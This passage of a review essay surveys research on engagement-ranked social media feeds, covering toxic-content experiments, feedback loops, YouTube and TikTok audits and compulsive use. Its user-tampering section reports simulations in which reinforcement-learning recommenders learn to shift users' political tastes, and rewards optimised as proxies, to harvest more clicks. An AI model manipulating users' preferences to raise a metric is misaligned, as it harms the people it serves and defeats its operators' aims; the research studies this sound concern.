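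Half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement-based feed, so civil posts by opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats, and each rated a feed from a single moment. The audit measured what people said about individual tweets in a survey, which is closer to reflection than scrolling is, but not the same as reflection.

### Hiding toxic posts

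If people engage with hostile posts that they don't want, removing the posts should reduce engagement without leaving people worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on engagement in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In 2022 they recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded activity. For the next six weeks it hid toxic text from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them. A post or comment counted as toxic if software predicted that more than three in ten people would find it so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might make someone leave a discussion.

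The extension hid about 7% of what the treated users would have seen, and other posts moved up to fill the gaps. The figures below come from the January 2025 draft.

| Outcome, per user per day | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes (9%) |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Time on Twitter | No significant change |
| Advertisements shown on Facebook | −2.3 (27%) |
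| Advertisements shown on Twitter | −0.6 (6%), marginally significant |
| Time on 38 other social sites | +1.8 minutes (22%) |

Users also opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, but likes and posts did not clearly fall. Toxic posts seem to draw people into reading arguments more than into publicly endorsing them. The overall effect on engagement was small (0.054 SD) and only marginally significant under a stricter calculation of the margin of error. In a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report that users spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and shifted to other sites.

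A company that cleaned up its feed on its own would therefore probably lose some advertising revenue, and some of its users' time would go to competitors. But critics of engagement may find the shift to other sites hard to explain. People spent more time on sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing, whereas people who had simply been freed from a bad habit might have closed the browser. They may have missed some of what the extension hid, even if they couldn't have said what it was.

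A separate survey experiment with 4,120 Americans compared engagement with welfare. Participants practised typing out social media posts, then said how much they would want to be paid to type out a hundred more. One practice post varied at random. In one pair of versions, the author expressed hatred of either Black people or Mondays, in otherwise identical sentences. In another pair, the author told the reader they were wrong, either politely or with an obscene insult. Participants could click to read the comments below, which took time and earned them nothing.

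Toxic versions of posts raised the share of people who clicked by 6.1 percentage points, from an average of about a third. But people shown toxic posts did not accept less money to read more, as they should have if clicking meant that they liked what they saw. Those who saw the racist post demanded $0.62 more on average, and the obscene insult made no difference to the amount. People also found the racist post less entertaining than its harmless version, at 24 points out of 100 against 35, though they found the insult slightly more entertaining than the polite version.

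This is weak evidence that engagement and welfare move in opposite directions. The $0.62 difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out their pilot study, or when they counted only people who had passed every comprehension check. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they still say that toxic posts trigger curiosity, but no longer that engagement and welfare diverge. The survey is still a reason not to read clicks as approval, since people clicked more on the racist post and showed no sign of enjoying it.

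Two of the same researchers, with others, then ran a similar field experiment that measured the mental health of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six weeks (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*). Contrary to most people's expectations, hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points, and increased loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so the harm did not come simply from seeing fewer posts.

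The damage was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and institutions. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where conversations are organised by topic rather than around friends. The researchers suggest that toxic posts often show users what people in their circle are arguing about, so hiding them leaves users feeling cut off.

This is a serious problem for the claim that engaging but unpleasant posts leave people worse off. It is less of a problem for the claim that people should get what they would choose on reflection, because users didn't choose which posts the extension hid. Where the researchers could identify a side, most of the toxic political posts it hid came from the user's own side. Participants in the Twitter audit tended to keep such posts when they could choose, so a blanket filter can miss what people want as badly as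 a count of clicks does.

### Surveys, paternalism and retention

Defenders of engagement can point out that surveys mislead too. People give answers that make them look good, they tire of being asked, and they may not know how they will feel tomorrow. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that existing methods of asking people about their values are either hard to apply widely or incomplete, and that researchers know little about how users weigh values against each other. Someone may want their news to be accurate, local and cheerful, and a yes-or-no question about a single post won't show which of these matters most to them.

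Satisfaction scores can also change when the posts stay the same. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half of them a filter for toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, even though the people who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who had not been offered it. A company that tracked only satisfaction could therefore raise its score by adding a filter that did nothing.

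Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys to check engagement rather than replace it. Surveys produce far too little data to rank every post, but a few thousand answers could show whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If the answers show that satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to a point and then falls, the feed is probably valuable but moreish, and the company might help people stop. The answers don't all have to be accurate, as long as the errors don't grow with engagement.

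The complaint about paternalism is harder to answer with data. If an adult keeps watching celebrity gossip, a company that shows them science documentaries for their own good is treating them like a child. Considered judgement isn't always wiser than impulse, either. People who plan to read serious essays and end up watching comedy may lack willpower, or they may have an inflated idea of themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the plan is the better guide. Users also bring their own tastes to a feed. In an experiment with 8 million people on a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts. Overall use fell by 35%, so people plainly valued something about the personalised feed or found it hard to resist.

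But a feed has to use some rule, and ranking by engagement is already a decision made on the user's behalf. No user chose to have a reply count ten times as much as a like, so changing that weight takes away nothing users asked for. The objection has more force against a company that ranks by its own theory of what people ought to want than against one that asks them or makes it easier to stop. A reminder to take a break is a mild way to make stopping easier. In the Kleinberg model, someone who still wants more can dismiss it with little inconvenience, while someone who is merely hooked gets a chance to leave.

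A third defence is that testing for long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, would correct the error without surveying users. Milli and colleagues expected something similar before the audit. They predicted that the engagement-based feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because Twitter had an interest in users returning. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Of the five main predictions, only this one failed.

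In the Kleinberg model, retention is a weak test because a user keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth at least as much as the alternative. The very moreish feed in the table therefore keeps its users although they gain nothing from it. The test is even weaker when the alternatives are poor, as when everyone's friends are on the same platform and an evening elsewhere is worth less. In the same example, cutting $W$ from 1 to 0.5 lets the company stretch visits from six items to twelve before the user quits.

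Competition doesn't necessarily help. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a smaller rival whose users partly ignore the harm that content does them. When users move away from the dominant platform, the platforms can respond by showing more harmful content, and the best outcome for users never arises in the model. Real markets may behave better. Retention is still worth measuring, since longer visits and fewer visitors together suggest that the feed has become moreish. Measuring it can identify a feed that drives people away, but not one that is just good enough to keep them.

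### Goodhart's law and AI alignment

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools start teaching only what the exam covers. Engagement may likewise have been a fair guide to what people valued before platforms began searching millions of posts for whatever scored highest.

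Searching for the most engaging post can itself cause harm, because it favors posts that pull on users' impulses as well as posts they value. Suppose that a post's engagement is the sum of its value to the user and its pull on their impulses, and that the two are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. The most engaging of a thousand posts will be about 2.3 standard deviations (SD) above average in both value and pull. Choosing by value alone would have found a post about 3.2 SD above average in value. Under these assumptions, the only harm is that the user misses a more valuable post.

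Now suppose that pull harms users by keeping them up or leaving them irritable. If a unit of pull does as much harm as a unit of value does good, the most engaging post is on average no better for them than a random one. If pull does twice as much harm, the most engaging post leaves them on average 2.3 units worse off than a random one would. Searching a million posts instead of a thousand with the same formula increases that loss to 3.4 units.

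This pattern is a central concern of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Designers often cannot write down what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. The system then finds cases where the proxy and the real aim differ. Recommenders are an early example at very large scale. They learn from behaviour and optimise hard, and they can cause harm without their builders intending it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on alignment, helped to fund the Twitter audit. Kleinberg and colleagues make the wider point that algorithms trained on human behaviour inherit its biases and inconsistencies, whether they rank posts or imitate expert judgements.

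The comparison has limits, because a recommender that ranks posts by predicted clicks needs no plan or aim of its own to cause these problems, and its operators can change a weight whenever they like. It is also unclear how often engagement is a poor measure of what the company wants. In the Kleinberg model, the company wants what is best for users and measures it badly, which is an alignment problem in the strict sense. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) instead describes an advertising-funded platform that profits from content that harms users, because such content goes together with more time on the site. That platform's ranking already does what the company wants, so measuring users' welfare better would not by itself change it. In this model, harmful content lowers what users will pay, so charging a subscription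 would remove the incentive to show it, unless people join mainly because others have.

Most real platforms probably have both problems. They also have a third, which neither calculation includes because both treat users' tastes as fixed. A system that learns from people's behaviour could raise engagement by finding posts that suit them better, or by gradually changing them so that they are easier to keep engaged.

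## How users, content makers and the system adapt to one another

In a feedback loop, recommendations change behaviour, and that behaviour then trains later recommendations. The system can narrow a feed by learning from responses to its own choices. Users can come to like what they keep seeing, and content makers can learn what ranks well and produce more of it. Researchers have repeatedly observed feeds narrowing on real platforms, but the evidence that a system might learn to change people's tastes still comes mostly from simulations.

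### How a small signal narrows a feed

A recommender finds out only how people respond to what it shows them. Suppose a new user finishes 50% of the cooking videos they see and 60% of the fitness videos, so they slightly prefer fitness. The system starts with ten of each. By chance, the user finishes six cooking videos and four fitness videos. From then on, the system fills all twenty places in each round with whichever topic has the higher completion rate so far. If the user goes on finishing exactly half of the cooking videos, the rounds look like this:

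| Round | Cooking shown | Fitness shown | Cooking rate so far | Fitness rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 53% | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 52% | 40% |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 51% | 40% |

The cooking estimate improves every round. The fitness estimate is 20 percentage points too low and stays there, because the system no longer collects the data that would correct it. Cooking would lead after the first round for about a quarter of users with these tastes, although the system would later switch back for some of them.

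The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn about them. If the system reserved two places per round for fitness, the estimates would on average cross after about six more rounds. X does something similar for new authors when it moves up one little-seen post. When the system's first guess was right, exploration fills places with videos the user likes less.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the phenomenon as a change in the data that results from using a predictive model. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a system that predicts someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself false, as when drivers crowd onto a road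 because a traffic forecast described it as clear.

They also show that there are two ways to get better at predicting. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ its replacement. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data people generate once $\theta$ is running, and $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ for the average error of $\theta$ on data $D$. Then

$$\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))=\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\text{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

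The first term on the right falls when the new model fits present behaviour better, which is ordinary learning. The bracketed term falls when launching the model makes behaviour easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. A company that looks only at the total error after launch cannot tell how much of an improvement came from learning and how much from steering.

Retraining doesn't necessarily correct the problem. If people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model, and the error function is well behaved, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, which fits the data it generates as well as any model could. A different model might still do better if launched, but the company couldn't tell this from the current model's data. The cooking feed has a similar problem, since nothing the user does there contradicts the low estimate for fitness.

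### When tastes change too

In the cooking example, only the feed changed, not the user. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) call such a restricted selection a filter bubble. They use "echo chamber" to mean the strengthening or weakening of a person's interest through repeated exposure. Other researchers use the terms differently. Pappalardo and colleagues, for example, apply "echo chamber" to groups rather than individuals.

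Jiang and colleagues simulated both effects together. A user saw five items at a time, and each click or non-click moved their interest in an item slightly up or down. Every method of choosing items except random selection soon narrowed the feed to the same five. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn those interests. Even random recommendations eventually produced extreme interests, because the researchers had assumed that exposure reinforces a user's existing interest or lack of it. The simulation did not test whether real interests behave this way, and people do get bored with repetition.

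A preference shift is a change in what a person likes, and some shifts would lead to more clicks. Certain tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them click more reliably. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click does not take these later gains into account. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise total reward over many steps, can produce recommendations that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later.

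*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a small example in which a system makes thirty recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing right-wing posts makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. If the system recommends only left-wing posts, the expected total is 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the limit, showing those first produces 1 expected click and the remaining twenty left-wing posts produce 15, for a total of 16. Each right-wing post produces at least 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post would in its place, so a system that maximised only the next click would never show one.

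The system in the simulation learned to spend the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. If the user was left-wing, it spent the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the rest of the session showing posts the user agreed with. It treated right-wing users the same way with the sides swapped, but not the centrist, from whom it could gain no clicks by doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations been unable to affect tastes. Training repeatedly produced this manipulative strategy, even though a cruder one earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for a third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source.

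Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose more consistently, and so are easier to satisfy, when they have some tastes than when they have others. They scored the items each user chose separately against the user's tastes at the time, the user's initial tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

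| System rewarded for | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, and scoring well on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system rewarded for long-run engagement produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but it showed people things they would originally have found worthless. Adding the two other measures to the reward largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The right baseline is open to dispute. If someone comes to love jazz through a feed, their preferences have shifted, and a system that held them to their starting tastes would not serve them well. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and treat large departures from the baselines as a reason to investigate rather than as proof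 of harm.

Both simulations show that a standard training method can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on a real platform, because the researchers designed the simulations to contain one. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule about opposing posts, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the system would act on its incentives. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The closest field evidence is an experiment on X in which the algorithmic feed had lasting effects on which accounts people followed, but such a change can happen without the system having learned a strategy to cause it.

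A recommendation system may not need to plan ahead to change users' tastes. X's published formula scores immediate responses, but a company that tests hundreds of formulas and keeps those that bring users back could end up with one that changes tastes profitably. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the system that didn't plan ahead also changed users' tastes, though less than the one that did.

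### What content makers learn

The best-known case of a ranking change altering what others post is Facebook's 2018 decision to favour interactions between people. According to a Wall Street Journal article that the U.S. Congress (2021) placed in a hearing record, Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing. Users were meant to spend more time with friends and family and less time passively consuming professional content. Staff warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place, and company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

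Political parties and BuzzFeed complained about Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed. Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an internal document from April 2019 in which a Facebook team reported, after a research trip to the European Union, that Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* adds that parties in Taiwan and India also said the change had pushed them to be more negative. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the content now spreading was junk science and disturbing news, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. Facebook defended the change and pointed to older causes, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

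BuzzFeed and the political parties had a motive to blame Facebook. But parties in very different political systems made the same complaint, and Facebook's researchers had little reason to invent a fault in their employer's product.

A simple game shows why editors might follow a ranking they dislike. Suppose two newspapers compete for readers on a platform that ranks angry headlines higher. The table shows how many readers the first paper gets, and the second paper faces the same payoffs.

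| | Rival stays calm | Rival turns angry |
|---|---|---|
| First paper stays calm | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| First paper turns angry | 70,000 | 40,000 |

The first paper gains 20,000 readers by turning angry, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both turn angry and end up with 40,000 readers each instead of the 50,000 each would have had if both had stayed calm. Whether this happens depends on the platform's weights. In the earlier example of a calm and an angry post, the calm one ranked first if a reply counted for less than 2.4 likes, and a weight that low would have given editors a reason to stay calm.

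A/B tests are bad at detecting how publishers adapt to a new ranking formula. Suppose a formula doubles the reach of angry headlines, and the company tests it on 1% of users. An editor who writes an angry headline during the test gains about 1% more readers, which is too few to notice, so editors don't change what they write. The test measures how users respond to the existing supply of posts, and that supply changes only after the company launches the formula. To see the effect in advance, the company would have to test the formula on a whole market with its own publishers, such as a single country.

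Creators can also respond to better incentives. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to favour high-quality news. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) found that individual German newspapers then posted a wider mix of political views on the platform, with the concentration of viewpoints within each outlet falling by about half a standard deviation. Such gains last only as long as the ranking stays in place, and later changes made news of any kind harder to find on Facebook, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

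In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using those of 188 left-leaning participants and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility in the engagement-based feed compared with the chronological one, as did accounts that Elon Musk, the platform's owner, replied to or retweeted. Accounts verified under the old system, such as businesses and government officials, lost visibility. The engagement-based feeds also contained about half as many different accounts (11,800 against 22,900). These are correlations from a single month and do not show that any account changed its style to benefit, but an account watching which others did well would have learned that agitating content was associated with greater visibility.

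Generative AI makes content cheaper to produce. If an average video earns $2, a maker loses money on one that costs $50 but profits from one that costs ten cents. The maker can also publish a hundred versions and copy whichever ranks best, which moves part of the search for engaging content from the platform to its suppliers. The larger supply could harm users. By the arithmetic in the section on engagement, where impulsive pull harms users more than value helps them, they are worse off choosing from a million posts than from a thousand. A larger supply could also help, since Jiang and colleagues found that a constantly growing pool of items was needed to rule out runaway interests in the worst case. But makers have an incentive to produce variations on what already succeeds, and a thousand new variations on one video would add little variety.

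### Filter bubbles and the YouTube rabbit hole

A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that narrows towards one kind of content as the user responds. That content can be harmless, such as videos about baking bread. The claim that YouTube radicalised people also requires that the recommendations become more extreme, and that people follow them to content they would not otherwise have watched.

An influential early audit by Ribeiro and colleagues looked for paths between videos. According to *AutoLike* (2025), they started from a few known radical channels and gathered related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations. This method could show that a chain of recommendations led to extreme channels, but not how many people followed such chains or whether they would have found the channels anyway.

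Later evidence was mixed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, note that bots (automated accounts) and people who blindly followed recommendations received ideologically biased ones. But records of real users showed no average rise in radical viewing over months or within a session. Neither kind of study compares what a user watched with what the same user would have watched under a different recommendation rule.

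Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared what people actually watched on YouTube with what they would have watched by only following recommendations. They used the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 who watched far-right content and 32 centrists. For each person, four bots first watched the same sixty videos from that history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next sixty videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations mechanically, one choosing the top item in the sidebar, one a random sidebar item and one a random homepage item.

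On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after thirty to forty videos, but a few remained on the homepage after ninety. Homepages took longer to adjust when the far-right history was longer.

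This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recent recommender pulls the typical viewer towards the far right. It applies only to the period after 2019, when YouTube made changes that it said cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody can rerun the experiment on the earlier system. The bots also imitated desktop users and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

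Calling the gap between person and bot the user's "preference", as the study does, raises a further problem. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, and some of these people may have acquired their tastes through years of earlier recommendations. The experiment holds those tastes fixed and measures where the recommender would lead next, so it cannot show whether the recommender helped to form them. The sidebar's average could also be moderate even if one of its thirty videos was extreme and the person picked that one.

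Research on filter bubbles elsewhere also finds that users play a large part in them. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, tracked political news among 10.1 million American users and found that users' choice of friends and their clicks filtered out more opposing content than the ranking did. In Efstratiou and colleagues' Twitter data, people with the same politics had fewer accounts in common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking mixed the two political sides a little.

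### Short-video feeds

Friends and subscriptions matter less on TikTok, where the feed relies heavily on how people respond to each video. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots that rewatched and liked every video on an assigned interest and followed its creator. TikTok began to favour the interest after about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the gaming bots' feeds, and food made up 52% of the food bots' feeds. The more a feed favoured the interest, the fewer new hashtags the bots encountered.

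Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how easily users can steer their TikTok feed away from a topic. They copied one account's viewing history onto several others, so that the copies started with equally personalised feeds and differed only in what they did next. In a test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and under 5% for accounts that pressed "Not interested", about the same as for a new account. The button works, but many users may never find it because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press.

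In the last stage, some accounts that had skipped a topic for 200 videos started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted an account as relapsed if it was then shown significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept skipping it.

| Topic | Share of a new account's feed | Share after showing interest | Runs with a relapse after skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 |
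| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 |

Relapses were rarer after "Not interested" was selected. A feed that responds to renewed interest is useful when the topic is cooking, but for someone trying to give up betting, a few lapses could bring back the videos they had spent days getting rid of.

Whether a feed narrows towards a subject or away from it depends on the subject. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, gave each of 32 accounts an interest in one of four contentious subjects and let them watch cooking videos as well. Over fifteen days, the eight accounts interested in climate change saw a total of 6 videos about it. Those interested in vaccines saw 126 on their subject, those interested in the flat-earth theory saw 735, and those interested in US politics saw 5,117.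 In the first three groups, cooking videos came to dominate the feeds. This is the reverse of a rabbit hole into misinformation, though the researchers could not say how much of the shift came from deliberate suppression and how much from the popularity of cooking.

### What fake accounts cannot show

These bots are far more consistent than people, who get bored with a topic and watch other things. The bots watch every video on their topic and skip almost everything else within a second or two, which probably makes their feeds narrow faster than most users' feeds would. Pecher and colleagues add that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones, and that their results hold for one country at one time. When four of their accounts watched both sides of US politics equally, the feed favoured left-leaning videos, whereas several earlier audits had found a tilt to the right.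 *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found more generally that such audits reproduce poorly and go out of date quickly.

Bot audits are good for testing user controls, because researchers can compare identical accounts that differ only in whether they use a particular button. They cannot measure how many real people end up in narrow feeds. They also cannot detect a shift in preferences, however long they run, because bots have no preferences to change. Detecting such a shift would require randomly assigning real people to different feeds for months and measuring what they choose without recommendations.

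## Compulsive use and whether it is addiction

A feed can keep people scrolling for longer than they want without changing what they like. Someone may enjoy cooking videos as much as they did a year ago and still wish they had put the phone down at eleven. People often call this addiction, but they use the word for several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Heavy use, habit, compulsive use and clinical addiction

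Heavy use means only that someone spends a lot of time on a platform. A shop owner who spends five hours a day answering customers on Instagram is a heavy user and may be content with that.

A habit is behaviour that becomes more likely because the person has done it before. For example, a commuter may open TikTok whenever the train doors close, without deciding to. Economists test for habits by checking whether using something less now leads people to use it less later. Many habits are welcome, such as a daily language lesson.

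Use is compulsive when people use something more than they want to and find it hard to cut back. It depends on the gap between intention and behaviour, not on the number of hours. Someone who resolves every night not to open the app in bed, and then scrolls for half an hour, fits the definition better than the shop owner.

Clinical addiction also requires serious consequences. The closest official definition is for gaming disorder, which is included in the World Health Organization's ICD-11, a manual that came into effect in January 2022. Donnelly, in *World Health Organisation Officially Recognises ‘Gaming Addiction’ as an Illness*, quotes the first two criteria, which are impaired control over gaming and giving it increasing priority over other activities. The person must also keep playing despite the harm, and the pattern must cause marked distress or significantly impair their family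 life, education or other important areas.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*), but only proposes criteria for internet gaming disorder (*Gaming disorder*, an Australian medical article). It does not recognise social media addiction, and researchers have not agreed on a name for it (*Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*).

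Without official criteria, researchers mostly adapt questionnaires about established addictions. These usually cover six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed: preoccupation with the activity, using it to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, withdrawal symptoms, conflict with other parts of life, and relapse.

### The design features

Critics usually blame compulsive use on five features of the product: unpredictable rewards, endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalisation.

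The argument about unpredictable rewards comes from research on conditioning. If a slot machine paid out on exactly every tenth pull, a player who had just won would know that the next nine pulls were worthless and could easily stop. If each pull instead had a one-in-ten chance of paying out, the next pull would always be as promising as the last. CFG cites behavioural research in which unpredictable rewards were especially effective at building habits. It compares these rewards to the engaging videos that turn up now and then in a feed, and to notifications that arrive at irregular times.

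The comparison with gambling suggests but does not show that unpredictable rewards make scrolling compulsive. Fishing and browsing second-hand bookshops also reward people unpredictably, and few people find them hard to give up. Gamblers also keep playing partly to win back their losses, and people scrolling have no losses to win back. A direct test would vary how predictably good videos appear while keeping the average quality of the videos the same.

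Endless scrolling and autoplay remove the points where people would stop and decide whether to go on. In the Kleinberg model, they would raise the chance that an item hooks the user. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes both as risky features that can encourage excessive engagement. The reasoning doesn't depend on gambling, but it needs its own test, in which a platform switches off autoplay for randomly chosen users and changes nothing else.

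Researchers have tested notifications and personalisation separately. CFG cites experiments in which even brief notifications interrupted people's work and made them perform worse, but those experiments measured distraction, not whether people used an app more than they wanted. The best evidence on personalisation is Kalra's experiment in India, in which use fell under random ranking. That drop does not show how much of the original use was compulsive.

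### Separating habit from self-control problems

To measure compulsive use, researchers need to know what people would choose for themselves in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured compulsive use and habit separately in *Digital Addiction*. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which program was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

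One randomly chosen group received about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, they used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. If past use had no effect on present use, the difference should have disappeared when the payments ended.

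A second, independently assigned treatment gave people a tool to set a daily time limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not immediately override them. People who expected to give in to temptation would have a reason to set a limit, but people with a strong habit they welcomed would not. Participants were not paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

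Participants understood their habits better than they acted on them. They correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments stopped. The researchers had announced the payments three weeks ahead, so someone who took habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully allow for habit.

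In that model, use leaves behind a stock of habit:

$$s_{t+1}=\rho(s_t+x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the amount of use in period $t$, $s_t$ is the stock of habit from earlier use, and $\rho$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much carries over to the next period. A larger stock makes the apps more attractive. Temptation adds $\gamma$ to the appeal of each unit of use at the moment of choosing, and people did not count this addition when they planned ahead.

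Temptation therefore raises use directly, and the extra use strengthens the habit. The 22 minutes that people cut with the time limits are a cautious estimate of the direct effect. With habit included, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. As a rough illustration, if every lasting extra minute of use eventually adds 0.54 minutes through habit, and those minutes add more in turn, the total is 22/(1 − 0.54), or about 48 minutes.

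The effect varies widely from person to person. In their 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put it at less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% had expressed no desire to change how much time they spent on their phones.

The 31% is a model estimate that depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade. The researchers also assumed that the time limits removed self-control problems completely. If the limits removed only some of them, the true figure would be higher. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and none were under 18.

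The 31% estimate measures how far people's use exceeds their own plans, whatever the reason. It is not the share of use that recommendation algorithms cause, because the experiment did not change anyone's feed and the six apps included web browsers. Someone can also spend too long reading messages from friends, or a football forum with no personalised ranking.

### Short video and the signatures of addiction

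Short video has become far more popular since 2020, and feeds such as TikTok's combine most of the suspect features. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested whether TikTok users behave as theories of drug addiction predict. One theory is that repeated exposure makes people want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Another is that drug use becomes so automatic that people continue even when the reward has lost its value.

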